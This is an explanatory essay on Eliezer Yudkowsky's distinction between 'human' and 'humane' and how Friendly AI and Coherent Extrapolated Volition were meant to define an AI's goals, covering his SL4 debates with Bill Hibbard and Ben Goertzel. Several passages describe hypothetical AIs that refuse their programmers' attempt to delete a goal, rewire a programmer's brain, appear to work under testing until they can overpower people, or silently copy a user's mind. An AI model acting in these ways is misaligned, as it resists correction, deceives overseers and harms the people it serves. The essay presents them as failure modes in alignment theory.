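# Human and Humane: Yudkowsky's Distinction and What Friendly AI Was Meant to Aim At

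## 2001 to 2002: an AI that learns and corrects human morality

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for an artificial intelligence that reliably benefits humans and does not harm them, however capable it becomes. Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher, came to believe that such an AI should aim at what is "humane", meaning what humans wish they were, and not simply at what they are or happen to want. He defined the word this way in 2003, but much of the thinking behind it dates from 2001.

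Yudkowsky was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit he had helped to start, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its founding to 27 July 2000. Some of the discussion of his ideas took place on a mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". A participant's memoir, *my recollection of how this all got started*, describes SL4 as an offshoot of an older futurist list, the Extropians. SL4 was meant for ideas too far beyond familiar technology for most people to discuss coherently, according to the memoir. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one.

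Yudkowsky thought two obvious ways of making an AI safe were dangerous. The first is to give it a fixed list of rules, like the laws Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (CFAI; Yudkowsky, 2001) describes an AI with three goals that it regards as correct by definition. When its programmers try to delete the third, the AI predicts that its future self will fulfil all three of its current goals if it refuses, but only two if it allows the deletion. It therefore refuses, and any mistake in the list becomes permanent. The second way is to have the AI serve whatever people currently want. In a comic dialogue in CFAI, a programmer tries to fix a badly stated goal by adding a higher one, his own satisfaction with the AI's goals, and the AI offers to rewire his brain so that he will be satisfied with anything.

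### Learning the causes behind a moral statement

CFAI's alternative starts by making the AI unsure of its own top-level goals. The AI treats "Friendliness" as something outside itself, which its current goals describe imperfectly, and it treats the programmers' remarks as evidence about it. In Yudkowsky's example, the AI thinks an action has a 90 per cent chance of being Friendly, and it knows roughly how often programmers comment and how often they are wrong. If a programmer then types that the action is Friendly, the probability rises to 99.86 per cent. If the programmer types that it is unFriendly, the probability drops to about 0.1 per cent. Such an AI has a reason to accept correction, because correction helps it find out what it is aiming for.

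Yudkowsky wanted the AI to look behind the programmers' moral statements for what he called shapers, the causes that produce moral conclusions. Suppose someone proposes that requests from people whose surnames end in "p" should count for half. Nearly everyone would refuse, seeing no reason for the exception. Pressed further, they would say that all people count equally. Yudkowsky traced this belief in equality to a mental habit, "moral symmetry", which leads us to expect that anyone who gets exceptional treatment has some exceptional attribute that accounts for it. An AI that has learned this habit as well as the verdict about surnames can work out answers to questions that nobody has yet put to it.

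Shapers also act on one another. People tend to accept a moral idea that spread because its supporters could argue for it in terms open to anyone, and to discount one that spread through appeals to hatred and fear. They also discount rationalizations and, most of all, false factual beliefs. When the programmers feel sure that something is wrong but cannot explain why, CFAI has them mark the judgement as an "anchor". The AI treats an anchor as a pointer to whatever actually went on in the programmer's mind, and keeps looking for the real reason even after the stated one fails.

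Once the AI has learned the shapers, it can correct a moral statement that rests on a mistake. In Yudkowsky's outline, a programmer asserts A, and the AI works out that A came from a shaper B plus a false belief C. It keeps B, replaces C with the true belief D, and derives a new moral statement E. Elsewhere in the document, he gives the example of an imaginary planet whose inhabitants fight in the legislature over whether to drive on the right or the left. Both parties want fewer accidents and value human life, but they disagree about which side of the road is safer. An AI that had learned the shaper would look at the accident figures instead of copying its programmer's opinion and enforcing it. Yudkowsky admitted that he could think of no interesting real dispute as clean as this one.

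Yudkowsky had a reason from evolutionary psychology to expect the repaired morality to be kind. People argue about morals in front of others, so they justify themselves in terms an audience can share, such as fairness and the public good. They also rationalize, which lets them profess those principles while looking after themselves. Because rationalization kept the principles from governing behaviour, natural selection could make the principles very generous without doing much harm to the people who professed them. He argued that without rationalization, the same principles would make us altruists almost all of the time. An AI would have no evolved tendency to rationalize.

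This is the earliest form of Yudkowsky's claim that correcting human morality by its own standards produces altruism. His later use of "humane" depends on that claim. It is a conjecture about evolution, and it works best for principles that people profess to a mixed audience. People who address only their own side can justify themselves by much narrower principles. Yudkowsky granted that some of the justifications an AI collected would be merely cultural, and he relied on repeated questioning to reach the deeper ones.

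### Undoing the makers' mistakes

Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to repair what its programmers had built, including the shaper machinery, and not just what they had told it. He called the method "causal validity semantics". The AI regards itself as the result of a chain of causes that runs from human minds through keystrokes to code, and it looks for places where something unintended got in. In his example, an AI is typing the word "friendly" when a stray "q" appears after "fr". The AI deletes the "q" because it came from outside the plan and there is no reason to think it an improvement. A bug in a line of code is the same sort of intrusion. So is a bad design that the programmers implemented faultlessly, since the resulting AI still isn't the one they set out to make. In each case the AI has grounds for rewriting itself as they should have written it. If they later decide that causal validity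 was itself a mistake, the AI should ideally agree and remove it too.

The reasoning relies on the rule that effects cannot have greater validity than their causes, which Yudkowsky believed lay very deep in human thought. The rule is good for catching errors, but it has no stopping point. Human values came from evolution, and evolution came from chemistry. Far enough back, there was nothing valid from which anything later could inherit validity. Yudkowsky answered that a rule that eliminates all value also eliminates any reason to apply it. He admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part", and expected that the AI could correct him if he was wrong.

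The system has no fixed foundation and is kept stable by renormalization, in which the AI uses its value system as a whole to judge each part and the history that produced it. Yudkowsky distinguished this from circular logic, in which a claim supports itself and any other claim could be supported the same way. "Obey the king, because the king commands it" is an example, since the argument works equally well with any other name. He thought a mature shaper network would contain only circular dependency, in which many different principles support one another and none justifies itself. A dislike of arbitrary exceptions, a demand for reasons and a respect for evidence might support one another in this way. If obedience to the king were added to such a network, the AI could use the other principles to recognize it as arbitrary. Yudkowsky expected the deepest principles to look more like rules of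 thinking than moral commands, and the system to be suspicious of any surface-level moral command that could justify itself.

The distinction is fair, but mutual support doesn't guarantee a good result, since cruel principles might also support one another. To guard against this, Yudkowsky required the AI to begin with a belief that altruism is good and rationalization bad. He thought it shouldn't matter where the belief came from, so long as the AI had it. He also wrote that the AI needs some correct content at the outset to find the right answer, so some of the qualities the procedure is supposed to discover have to be put in at the start. Given enough of that content, he concluded, a renormalizing AI could correctly handle any moral problem a human could. He called this conclusion recent and "still very tentative", and said he wouldn't be surprised if it needed correction.

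### "The Actual Definition of Friendliness"

If the programmers supply the starting material, their personal values might influence everything that follows. In CFAI's FAQ, Yudkowsky takes up the question of who he is to decide what Friendliness is, and his reply begins "Absolutely nobody!" He replies more fully in the section of CFAI titled "The Actual Definition of Friendliness".

Yudkowsky divided a human being into three layers. The panhuman layer consists of the complex mental adaptations that at least 99 per cent of people share. He argued from genetics that this layer exists, because an adaptation that needs many genes working together can evolve only if each of those genes is already common, so complex adaptations end up in everyone. The Gaussian layer consists of quantities that vary along a bell curve, such as levels of ability or the strength of an emotion. The personality layer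 consists of the beliefs and ideas a person picks up in life. Yudkowsky defined programmer independence to mean that the AI's values should ultimately rest on the panhuman and Gaussian layers and use nothing from its programmer's personality.

People still vary within the panhuman layer, so Yudkowsky proposed superposing everyone's preferences. He treated the possible states of the world as points in a space, and each person's preference as a cloud that is denser where a state satisfies the preference better. He thought that overlaying the clouds of all humanity would produce a slightly larger cloud with a clear centre. The AI would make an exception for abilities that are good by the shaper network's standards, and set them at the top end of the human range or beyond it.

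Selfish preferences should add up to very little, since each person's centres on a different person, while altruistic ones should accumulate, especially those people state in impartial terms. Yudkowsky compared selfish preferences to ordinary light and altruistic ones to a laser, in which the waves are in step and reinforce one another. He used the comparison again in 2004, in Coherent Extrapolated Volition. He called the target "normative altruism", where "normative" means the ideal form of a way of thinking rather than the form found in actual people.

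He also asked whether this was fair, and answered with an example of two children dividing a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should each get half. Splitting the difference would give the boy three-quarters, which is plainly unfair, so fairness can't be a compromise between every demand. If 95 per cent of people agree that an equal split is fair, the remaining 5 per cent, who each claim the whole solar system, do not change the result. Yudkowsky wrote that compromise may settle matters at higher layers, but that a majority vote of superposed humanity settles this one.

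An example with invented numbers shows what the adding-up does. A hundred people have a fortune to divide. Each wants all of it for themselves with strength 10 and wants an equal split with strength 1. Sixty of them also hate some group and want, with strength 3, to see it suffer.

| Wish | People who share it | Strength in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it for one particular person | 1 | 10 | 10 |
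| An equal split | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Harm to the hated group | 60 | 3 | 180 |

Everyone feels greed ten times as strongly as fairness, yet fairness still beats any one person's greed by ten to one, which is the effect Yudkowsky was counting on. But the hatred beats both. The selfish wishes fail to add up because each favors a different person, not because they are bad. A hatred with a common target adds up just as fairness does. A majority vote does not help, since sixty of the hundred would vote for the harm. Subtracting opposition might help. If the other forty resist with strength 3 each, the net total for the harm falls to 60, below the equal split, but if they resist with strength 1 each, it is 140, still above the equal split. CFAI's definition includes no rule for subtracting opposition.

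The layers give some protection. Hatred of a particular people is learned, so it belongs to the personality layer, which Yudkowsky did not expect to matter to the final outcome. An inherited vice is harder to keep out. According to a summary of CFAI on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI alignment, Yudkowsky classed retaliation as a complex functional adaptation of certain animals, including humans, and his genetic argument implies that everyone has such adaptations. People retaliate against different enemies, but their general approval of revenge could add up. Adding up therefore does not filter out shared vices, and renormalization has to remove them. The vice would have to be rejected because it conflicts with the rest of the network, which includes a distrust of ideas that feed on hatred and fear. Whether this would happen depends on the relative strength of the shapers,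 which the comparison with light does not help determine.

Yudkowsky did not insist on a single perfect answer. He asked for at least as much agreement as ordinary intuitions already show. For example, probably 95 per cent of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity for the sake of a mathematical proof. He also required the AI to do no worse than any living human would after becoming superintelligent, and he wanted any choice left open to matter far less to each person than the gain everyone shares.

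### Why another team's AI should agree

A year later, Yudkowsky (2002) restated the purpose of CFAI in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a reply on SL4 to a reader named Anand. He complained that people took CFAI as an account of how to stop machines from turning on us, when he had written it to explain how to make it not matter who the programmers are. One reason was practical: a self-improving AI might last for ever, or make a choice with everlasting effects, so if the outcome depended delicately on where the AI started, any flaw in its programmers could do permanent damage. Another was ethical: a few programmers would be acting on behalf of all humanity, and if the AI's values leaned towards theirs, they would be stealing something that belongs to everyone. He therefore proposed a "Law of Programmer Symmetry", under which programmers should follow a strategy they would be comfortable seeing another team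 follow.

The post describes how an AI might work back from one team's values to humanity's. It compares the programmers' moral judgements to large molecules that are distinctive to each person but contain some atoms common to the species, such as sympathy. The AI models how a programmer's altruism arises, then replaces the programmer's strength of altruistic feeling in the model with a typical or maximal one. If the programmers recognise the result as a stronger and more altruistic philosophy, the AI may take a step away from them. It then values what they say because it is altruistic, instead of valuing altruism because they advocate it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that at first "normative" can only mean what the programmers call normative. Each step away from the programmers depends on their approval, so a blind spot shared by the whole team could survive quite a few steps.

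Anand also asked why CFAI's provisional idea of good behaviour gave so much weight to people's volition. Yudkowsky answered that he had earlier favoured a morality of life, truth and joy. He had then come to think that people may legitimately disagree about these, and that somebody's wish to die outweighs the value he himself puts on life, so freedom became the central good. By June 2002 he was leaning part of the way back, towards an AI that respects freedom but also has its own conception of the good. That conception might come from a majority vote, but he preferred that the AI hold one typical morality from the range of best ones, because he doubted that following a vote is the same as having a morality. This preference fits poorly with the superposition of 2001, in which majorities decided the most basic questions.

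Six days later, in a second reply, *Re: QUES: CFAI +*, Yudkowsky (2002) described the aim as a wish that any team could pass to its AI, that it be the best AI that they or any other team could have made. Anand had pressed him for evidence that common moral traits exist. Yudkowsky pointed to "The Psychological Foundations of Culture", an essay by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, which explains why complex adaptations are almost always common to a species. That argument is about adaptations in general and does not identify a moral one.

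The same post contains a scripted conversation between a programmer and an AI named Aileen, which Yudkowsky thought should have been in CFAI from the start. They discuss the comic dialogues in which a programmer watches in horror as a badly designed AI misunderstands him. Those AIs lacked the parts they would have needed to recognize what was missing. Aileen learns to treat a programmer's horror as a fallible sign of a design error. Selfish programmers, for example, might be horrified that their AI had become altruistic and would not make them kings of the world. To tell the two cases apart, Aileen has to consider what the programmers would think if they were more intelligent. A programmer whose AI was about to turn the universe into copies of him would still object, while the selfish programmers would no longer object to their AI's altruism.

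Aileen points out that in a real case of this kind its own foundations would be at fault, and they would make it look right to itself. The programmer answers that an AI that gives way to programmers who are wrong can probably put things right later, while one that defies programmers who are right may never get the chance. Aileen adds that programmers who start to contradict their own earlier advice about spotting mistakes, in order to win its agreement, are probably the ones in error. The dialogue is a specification written as a play, and Yudkowsky warned that a team that found itself having such a conversation would be far behind in teaching its AI. He did say, tentatively, that the AI should be able to perceive any failure he could imagine as wrong.

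In the exchange that goes furthest, Aileen supposes that every human who becomes more intelligent also becomes selfish, with no altruism left. The programmer tells it to look further back than those people and to respect all six billion living humans equally, and adds, a little less confidently, that it should value those not yet born. Aileen notices that the enhanced humans, though each is out for themselves, would still agree that future people are worth nothing. The programmer would say that Aileen should defy even this unanimous conclusion, but feels "highly tentative" about it and wants Aileen to check any such reasoning with a programmer. Here the procedure produces a result without compassion, and Yudkowsky, with hesitation, lets compassion override it.

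## 2003 to early 2004: "humane" is defined and first criticized

Yudkowsky called the values he wanted an AI to have "humane" some months before he defined the word. He used it in May 2003 in an argument on SL4 with Bill Hibbard, a University of Wisconsin computer scientist who had written a book on safe machine intelligence.

### The exchange with Bill Hibbard

In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) attacked CFAI's definition of its target, among other things. ("SIAI" is the Singularity Institute.) Hibbard argued that an AI would have to know most of humanity very well to separate what all humans share from what is personal. Only a superintelligence could do that, and the AI would need a great deal of learning to become one. CFAI left it to "programmers" to guide the learning until then, and Hibbard expected them to work for whoever owned the largest computers. A company's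 AI would then start out valuing profit, and a government's, political and military power. He wanted elected governments, pushed by a strong public movement, to regulate what AIs value.

Yudkowsky replied within hours. He did not think a young AI should act in the world at all. If it had to, it might as well do what its programmer said, "maybe with its own humane veto", because it would probably be no closer to humaneness than the programmer and would understand the world no better. He conceded that the theory would be unfinished until somebody could specify how to teach the AI, and he called CFAI "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would refer only to things that physically exist, the sensory information the AI receives and the computations it knows how to perform.

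Hibbard agreed that young AIs should have limited access to the world, but pointed out that an AI cannot converge on what humanity has in common without access to large numbers of people. Yudkowsky's 2002 posts partly answer this, since an AI that works outwards from one team's judgements could learn a lot from a few people. But those few people could not teach it how people vary, so a weaker form of Hibbard's objection stands. The builders choose only the AI's starting values, but Yudkowsky had no specification that kept the final values from depending on them.

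He was less worried about this than Hibbard because he thought there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a particular set of values would also know how to give it a set that represented the species, and he found it hard to believe that a person who had mastered such a difficult art would use it for something "small and mean". People who tried without mastering it would destroy the world rather than take it over, because the AI would not do what they thought they had told it to do. The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Skill at a hard technical problem is poor evidence of generosity, and Yudkowsky gave no other evidence that such people would be generous.

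The same reply contains his main addition to the 2001 theory. He pointed out how recently American women and Black Americans had been kept from voting, and concluded that people of the future would almost certainly regard his own generation as barbarians too. He argued that it would be no fairer for one civilization to stamp its morality on the next billion years than for one person to do so. The AI therefore needed to get from us the capacity for moral growth, not "a morality frozen in time". In CFAI he had wanted the AI's values not to depend on who built it. Now he also wanted them not to depend on the century in which it was built. He called an AI that understood moral improvement "a real mind in the humane frame of reference".

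Hibbard, like Yudkowsky, wanted an AI's values to change. He proposed starting with simple measures of human happiness, so that the AI's values would evolve as human values did. His AI would follow any change in people, including changes it caused itself. Yudkowsky's would be harder to build because it would have to distinguish improvements from other changes, which requires some account of what makes a change an improvement.

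Later that month Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would make things safer. Hibbard suggested requiring any learning machine above a certain computing power, perhaps 10^15 operations a second, to have human happiness as its only initial value. Experts on human behaviour would train a program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to bring about more of what the program recognized.

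Yudkowsky objected that an AI could satisfy this with "euphoride", evidently a drug that makes people euphoric, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Tests would not reveal the problem, because the AI would seem to work for as long as it lacked the power to replace people or calculated that it would lose the fight. Hibbard replied that only an unintelligent machine would behave like this. An intelligent one would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family life, food, freedom, friends and meaningful work, much as a baby that at first likes only warmth, milk and smiles comes to love its mother. Hibbard added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and had never been tempted to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

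Hibbard's example counts against him. An AI with a good model of the world can tell a happy wife from a doll with a tape recorder, but if it values the sound, it has no reason to prefer the wife. Hibbard prefers her because he already cares about her. In a later reply, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, Hibbard said that a recognizer more accurate than any human would not be fooled by tiny smiling faces. Such a recognizer would also reject the mannequins, but it wouldn't rule out the drug, since drugged people really would smile.

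Hibbard replied that the mannequin argument works against any value tied to something observable. Yudkowsky avoided it, he said, only by not tying his AI's goal to anything, which left a designer free to interpret the goal however he liked. This was a fair complaint by Yudkowsky's own standard for a finished theory.

The two men also disagreed about how AI would arrive. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that rapidly improves itself into a superintelligence, and was prepared to leave anything less to ordinary politics. Hibbard (2003) collected the exchange on a web page, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, where he mentions that another participant, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, suggested that the speed of the change was a key point in the dispute. In his parting complaint, Hibbard saw an irony in people who claim to act in humanity's best interests while feeling contempt for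 ordinary humans and their votes. An AI that serves what people wish they were is open to the same suspicion, because its makers can always say that objectors are not yet the people they wish to be.

### The definition of August 2003

On 23 August 2003 Yudkowsky sent a message to the philosopher Nick Bostrom on WTA-Talk, the mailing list of the World Transhumanist Association. (Transhumanists favour using technology to extend human abilities.) *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004) quotes the key passage, which begins, "The important thing is not to be human but to be humane." Yudkowsky wrote that Hitler was "a human monster", however much we might like to think him inhuman, and that Gandhi is not famous for being remarkably human. He argued that human traits are open to moral criticism even if they are natural. Empathy and a sense of fairness are good, while the tendency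 to tribalism has "left deep scars on human history". If being human has value, it is because we have the beginnings of humaneness in us, among them compassion, curiosity, humour and "the wish to be a better person". Preserving human nature as it stands would mean worshipping the bad in it along with the good. He concluded that "human" is what we are and "humane" is "what we, as humans, wish we were". He considered human nature a reasonable place to start, provided we are willing to go beyond it.

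Yudkowsky probably wrote this for the Transhumanist FAQ, the association's introduction to its ideas, which Bostrom was revising. The revision, published that October, includes the passage almost word for word as its answer to whether transhuman technologies will make us inhuman. The current version, Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, still includes the passage and credits Yudkowsky with editorial help on the 2003 revision.

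It answers that question well. The examples of Hitler and Gandhi show that we already judge people by a standard other than whether they are human, so a change to human nature is not bad just because it is a change. But Yudkowsky explains the standard in two ways. He gives a formal definition, in which humane is whatever we wish we were and we have to look at our wishes to find out what that is. He also gives a substantive one, in which humane means compassionate, fair, curious and able to laugh. He moves from the list to the formula with the words "one might say", as if the formula only summed up the list.

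The formal and substantive readings give different results when somebody has the wrong wishes. A militiaman may sincerely wish he were harder, so that pity would not interfere with his duty to his own side. Many people admire that kind of loyalty and wish they had more of it. On the formal reading, hardness is then part of what is humane, at least for them, while on the substantive reading it is part of the tribalism that Yudkowsky condemns. Yudkowsky could reply that the militiaman would wish otherwise if he understood more, and his scripted dialogue of 2002 relied on that kind of correction. But the definition refers to the wishes we actually have, not the ones we would have if we understood more.

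One item on the list, the wish to be a better person, belongs to both readings. Yudkowsky admires it as a quality, and the formal procedure starts from it, since someone without it has no wishes of the relevant kind. But it does not reconcile the two readings, because the militiaman also wishes to be a better person and has his own idea of what "better" means.

The FAQ also applies the distinction to happiness. If our brains return to a fixed level of happiness whatever happens to us, this may be a design flaw, one of the things "we will end up defining as human, but not humane". This is the formal reading, which leaves people in the future to decide what is humane.

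Yudkowsky also joked about the idea. *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (Yudkowsky, 2003), posted to SL4 on 2 October, lists what might happen to players of a role-playing game who botch building a Friendly AI. In one result, the AI has absorbed "the humane sense of humor" and become an incorrigible practical joker. In another, it has absorbed "the humane emotion of romance" and falls madly in love with everyone. Both AIs fail despite having a humane quality, because a list of good qualities does not settle how much of each to have or when to use it. In a third, the AI decides that history would have been gentler if intelligence had evolved from bonobos, and re-extrapolates itself with a "bonobone" morality instead of a humane one, so that all social decisions require group sex. Here "humane" means derived from humans, as "bonobone" means derived from bonobos. The joke depends on this formal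 reading, in which the same procedure gives a different morality when it starts from a different ape.

In another entry, which is close to a philosophical thought experiment, the AI asks your advice about a tribe of !Kung, a people of southern Africa, who need medical help. It cannot reach them without cameras, which would terrify them if they knew, although they would almost certainly come to see that cameras are harmless. The AI asks whether it is humane to help them anyway. If you say yes, it silently copies your mind into a computer, because the question was really about you. Anyone who lets an AI act on the wishes people would have after correction has to accept that it may do the same to them.

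By the following spring, the Singularity Institute was using the word to describe itself. In the heading of its May 2004 bulletin, *The SIAI Voice*, which Emerson (2004) sent to SL4, the institute calls itself "a nonprofit and community for humane AI research".

### Goertzel's critique

Goertzel was a sympathetic critic whose praise Yudkowsky had printed at the front of CFAI. In his essay of 17 February 2004, Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky had read a draft and felt it did not do his theory justice. Goertzel was still not certain he understood the theory, so he criticized a position he had constructed himself, "Humane AI", which he thought was similar. He allowed that Friendly AI might have answers he had missed. Under Humane AI, an ethical system is humane to the extent that the average person would judge it good after careful thought and discussion.

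In a note, Goertzel says Yudkowsky denied that humaneness was an ethical principle at all, and adds that they probably defined the terms differently. Yudkowsky may have meant that a principle is something you can write down and give to an AI, whereas humaneness was something for the AI to find out about, as Friendliness had been in CFAI. If so, Goertzel treated as a rule something that Yudkowsky wanted the AI to investigate. His objections still have force, because the AI would need a method for investigating it.

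Goertzel first objects that the result may depend on how one combines people's wishes. Suppose ten people, after much thought, score two ethical systems out of ten. Six of them give the first system 7 and the second 6, while the other four give the first 1 and the second 6. The first system wins a vote by six to four, but the second has the higher average, 6 against 4.6. The phrase "what we wish we were" doesn't specify which rule to use. How much this matters depends on how far people disagree after careful thought, which Goertzel left to a future science of human ethics. Yudkowsky was betting that they would agree on most of what matters.

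Goertzel's next example is belief in God, which most people hold and most consider a good and important part of human nature. It is therefore part of both what we are and what we wish we were, which makes it humane by definition. Goertzel thought that nearly all ethical systems containing it had done overwhelming harm, and that he had a duty to keep it out of any AI he helped build.

This is a good objection to an AI that averages present opinions, but a much weaker one to CFAI, in which the AI corrects moral views that rest on false beliefs about the world. If there is no God, such an AI would drop the belief and whatever depends on it, and if there is one, the believers were right. The objection still applies only where people value faith for its own sake, whatever the evidence. Goertzel acknowledged that it looked "bizarrely egomaniacal" for one man to overrule humanity, but defended himself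 by pointing out that most people had once thought slavery ethical. The example supports Yudkowsky at least as much, since people changed their minds about slavery without help from an AI with better principles.

Goertzel conceded that enough information and discussion might have freed earlier generations from that mistake, but he saw no existing institution that could lead the whole species through that process. An AI might, but what would it value in the meantime? If it starts from current human ethics, does it also start with a belief in God and reincarnation? This is again Hibbard's question about the early values, and CFAI's corrections do not fully answer it, because something has to guide the AI before it learns to make those corrections.

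Goertzel's last objection was to the obvious way to repair the definition, which is to ask what humans would wish they were if they were wiser. He argued that deciding who counts as wiser requires an ethical standard beyond anything that humans are or wish. That is only partly true, because some of wisdom consists of knowing more facts and making fewer errors of reasoning, and we can recognize those improvements without settling any moral question. But they may not be enough. In the 2002 dialogue, Yudkowsky's programmer would not defer to humans who had lost their altruism by becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky (2004) offered an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in May of that year.

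### Voluntary Joyous Growth

Goertzel's alternative, Voluntary Joyous Growth, was to maximize happiness, growth and choice. He thought maximizing happiness alone might produce a universe that consists of one endless orgasm and contains no real minds, so he added growth, by which he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. But happiness and growth together might favour painlessly replacing humans with something happier and more productive, so he added choice. He left compassion out because he expected a moderate amount of it to follow from the rest, since being good to others is usually an effective way to get their help.

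In *ethics, joyous growth, etc*, an SL4 post of 2 February, Goertzel (2004) had distinguished abstract principles about what is desirable from specific ethical rules and whole ethical systems. In the essay he also argues that an AI that keeps rewriting itself is more likely to retain an abstract principle than a "big messy habit-network" like humaneness. This was his "essential complaint" against Friendly AI. He presented it as an intuition and proposed to test it on simple self-modifying programs. The AI in CFAI that refuses to let its programmers delete a goal is a reason to doubt this, since it would defend a messy goal as readily as an abstract one. An AI with an abstract goal may also keep the word "happiness" but gradually change what it applies the word to.

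The problem of adding up wishes, which Goertzel raised against humaneness, returns in his own principle as a problem of weights. He accepted that nobody can maximize three things at once and that different weights would lead to different outcomes, but he gave no rule for choosing the weights. A great deal depends on that choice. When two beings' wills conflict, his AI sides with the one whose choice will lead to more happiness and growth in the universe as a whole. If a superintelligence wanted the matter in your body for some joyful and intricate purpose, your refusal would count for something, but Goertzel does not say that it would count for enough to stop it.

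He has no better answer to the question of a prior standard. He called the definition of happiness a serious problem and the notion of choice a "can of worms", and said that the choice of a basic principle must ultimately be non-rational. To support his principle, he suggested that joy, growth and choice are "universal attractors", patterns that tend to arise in many different systems and from many starting points. But a pattern can be common without being good, and he himself thought that an AI greedy for power might be an attractor, hard to stop once started. He doubted, though, that one would arise unless somebody programmed it to want power.

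Goertzel had rejected the idea of asking what wiser humans would wish, but he relies on a very similar idea elsewhere in the essay. There he discusses a rule suggested by Rafal Smigrodzki, another member of SL4: "Find rules that will be accepted." Goertzel notes that people often accept rules that are bad for them, out of ignorance or self-delusion, so he changes the rule to finding rules that a community would accept as its knowledge, intelligence and self-awareness increase. He says the result is very like Voluntary Joyous Growth.

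One advantage of the principle is that Goertzel could state it at the outset, so an AI could begin with it before studying humanity, and critics could see what they were being asked to accept. He argued that this approach would not sacrifice humaneness, because an AI following his principle would create a Humane AI anyway if that AI would make people happier, help them grow and be something they chose. That is true only when the human choice also scores best for the universe as a whole, and the superintelligence case shows how it might not.

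Goertzel did not want to impose the principle on anyone. He admitted that it reflected his modern American culture, and he hoped that "the collective wisdom and feeling of a broad group of human beings" would choose the principle that guides the AI. But he had rejected humaneness because of people's near-universal delusions, and this would leave the choice to those same people. They would also need a way to combine their wishes.

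## 2004: humaneness inside Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In June, Yudkowsky (2004) announced in *Update to Friendly AI theory* that he had posted an essay on what a Friendly AI is supposed to do. The essay, then titled "Collective Volition", is now called Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV). It divides the problem of Friendly AI into three parts. The easiest in theory is keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, and the hardest is designing a goal that does not lead the AI to wipe everyone out. Choosing "something nice to do with the AI" falls between them in difficulty, and CEV is a proposal only about that choice.

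### What Fred asks for and what he wants

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but he wants box B in the sense that he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition". Someone who knows where the diamond is and gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him.

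Fred would also be happier with box B, but Yudkowsky did not want an AI that merely aims to leave people satisfied. Such an AI could give Fred the empty box and alter him to like it. In an SL4 post of 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky explained that the AI should treat its own decision-making as an approximation of what humankind would decide after extrapolation, rather than treat human wishes as something external to satisfy. Extrapolation here means working out how people would think if they were better informed and otherwise improved.

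Most questions are harder than the one about the boxes. Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different courses of education might lead him to write different AIs. But his present wishes are still relevant, because he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

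### Where the word "humane" comes in

CEV is defined as what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together, and "were more the people we wished we were". Knowing more corrects Fred's guess about the boxes. Thinking faster includes thinking better. For example, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky added the condition about growing up together because nobody develops alone in a padded cell, and because he wanted to include the social forces that make people nicer.

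The rest of the definition limits how the AI uses the results. It should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and leave options open where the future depends on decisions humanity has yet to make. People's wishes also determine which of their desires the AI counts, and whether it should keep using this procedure.

Under the clause about the people we wished we were, Yudkowsky repeats his 2003 distinction between "human" and "humane" and adds that our extrapolated volition has to include our aspiration to humaneness as well as our humanity. The surrounding clauses change what "humane" means. The 2003 definition referred to the wishes people actually have, but in CEV, knowing and thinking more can also change what kind of person someone wishes to be. If an ideal rests on a false belief, correcting the belief may remove the ideal.

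To show how the clause works, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve because, Fred says, Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. An AI that can read Fred's mind finds that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. It also finds that he decided to kill Steve because he hates him, and that his talk of protecting others is a rationalization. It then works out that if Fred hated less, he would reject the killing and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

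The conclusion depends on several of these facts together. If the AI knew only that Fred was rationalizing, it could not rule out that he would admit to the hatred and kill Steve anyway. If it knew only that a less hateful Fred would spare Steve, it would have no reason to prefer that version of Fred to one with less pity, who would kill Steve sooner. The AI reduces the hatred and leaves the pity alone because Fred himself wants to be rid of hatred.

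If Fred honoured revenge and wished he were less squeamish about it, he would be like the militiaman who wants to be harder. Under the same clause, his wish to be a better person would then strengthen the case for killing Steve. The other clauses might still save Steve, because Fred may be wrong about what Steve has done, or may give up his code after long argument with people who don't share it.

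### A strong veto and a weak command

Yudkowsky introduces three rough measures of how far the AI should trust an extrapolation, and expects better theory to replace them. Spread is unpredictability. If you have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute, your volition about bananas is spread out. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain your volition to your current self. You would readily agree with a volition at short distance. At medium distance, you would need a lot of education and argument before the answer seemed obvious, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

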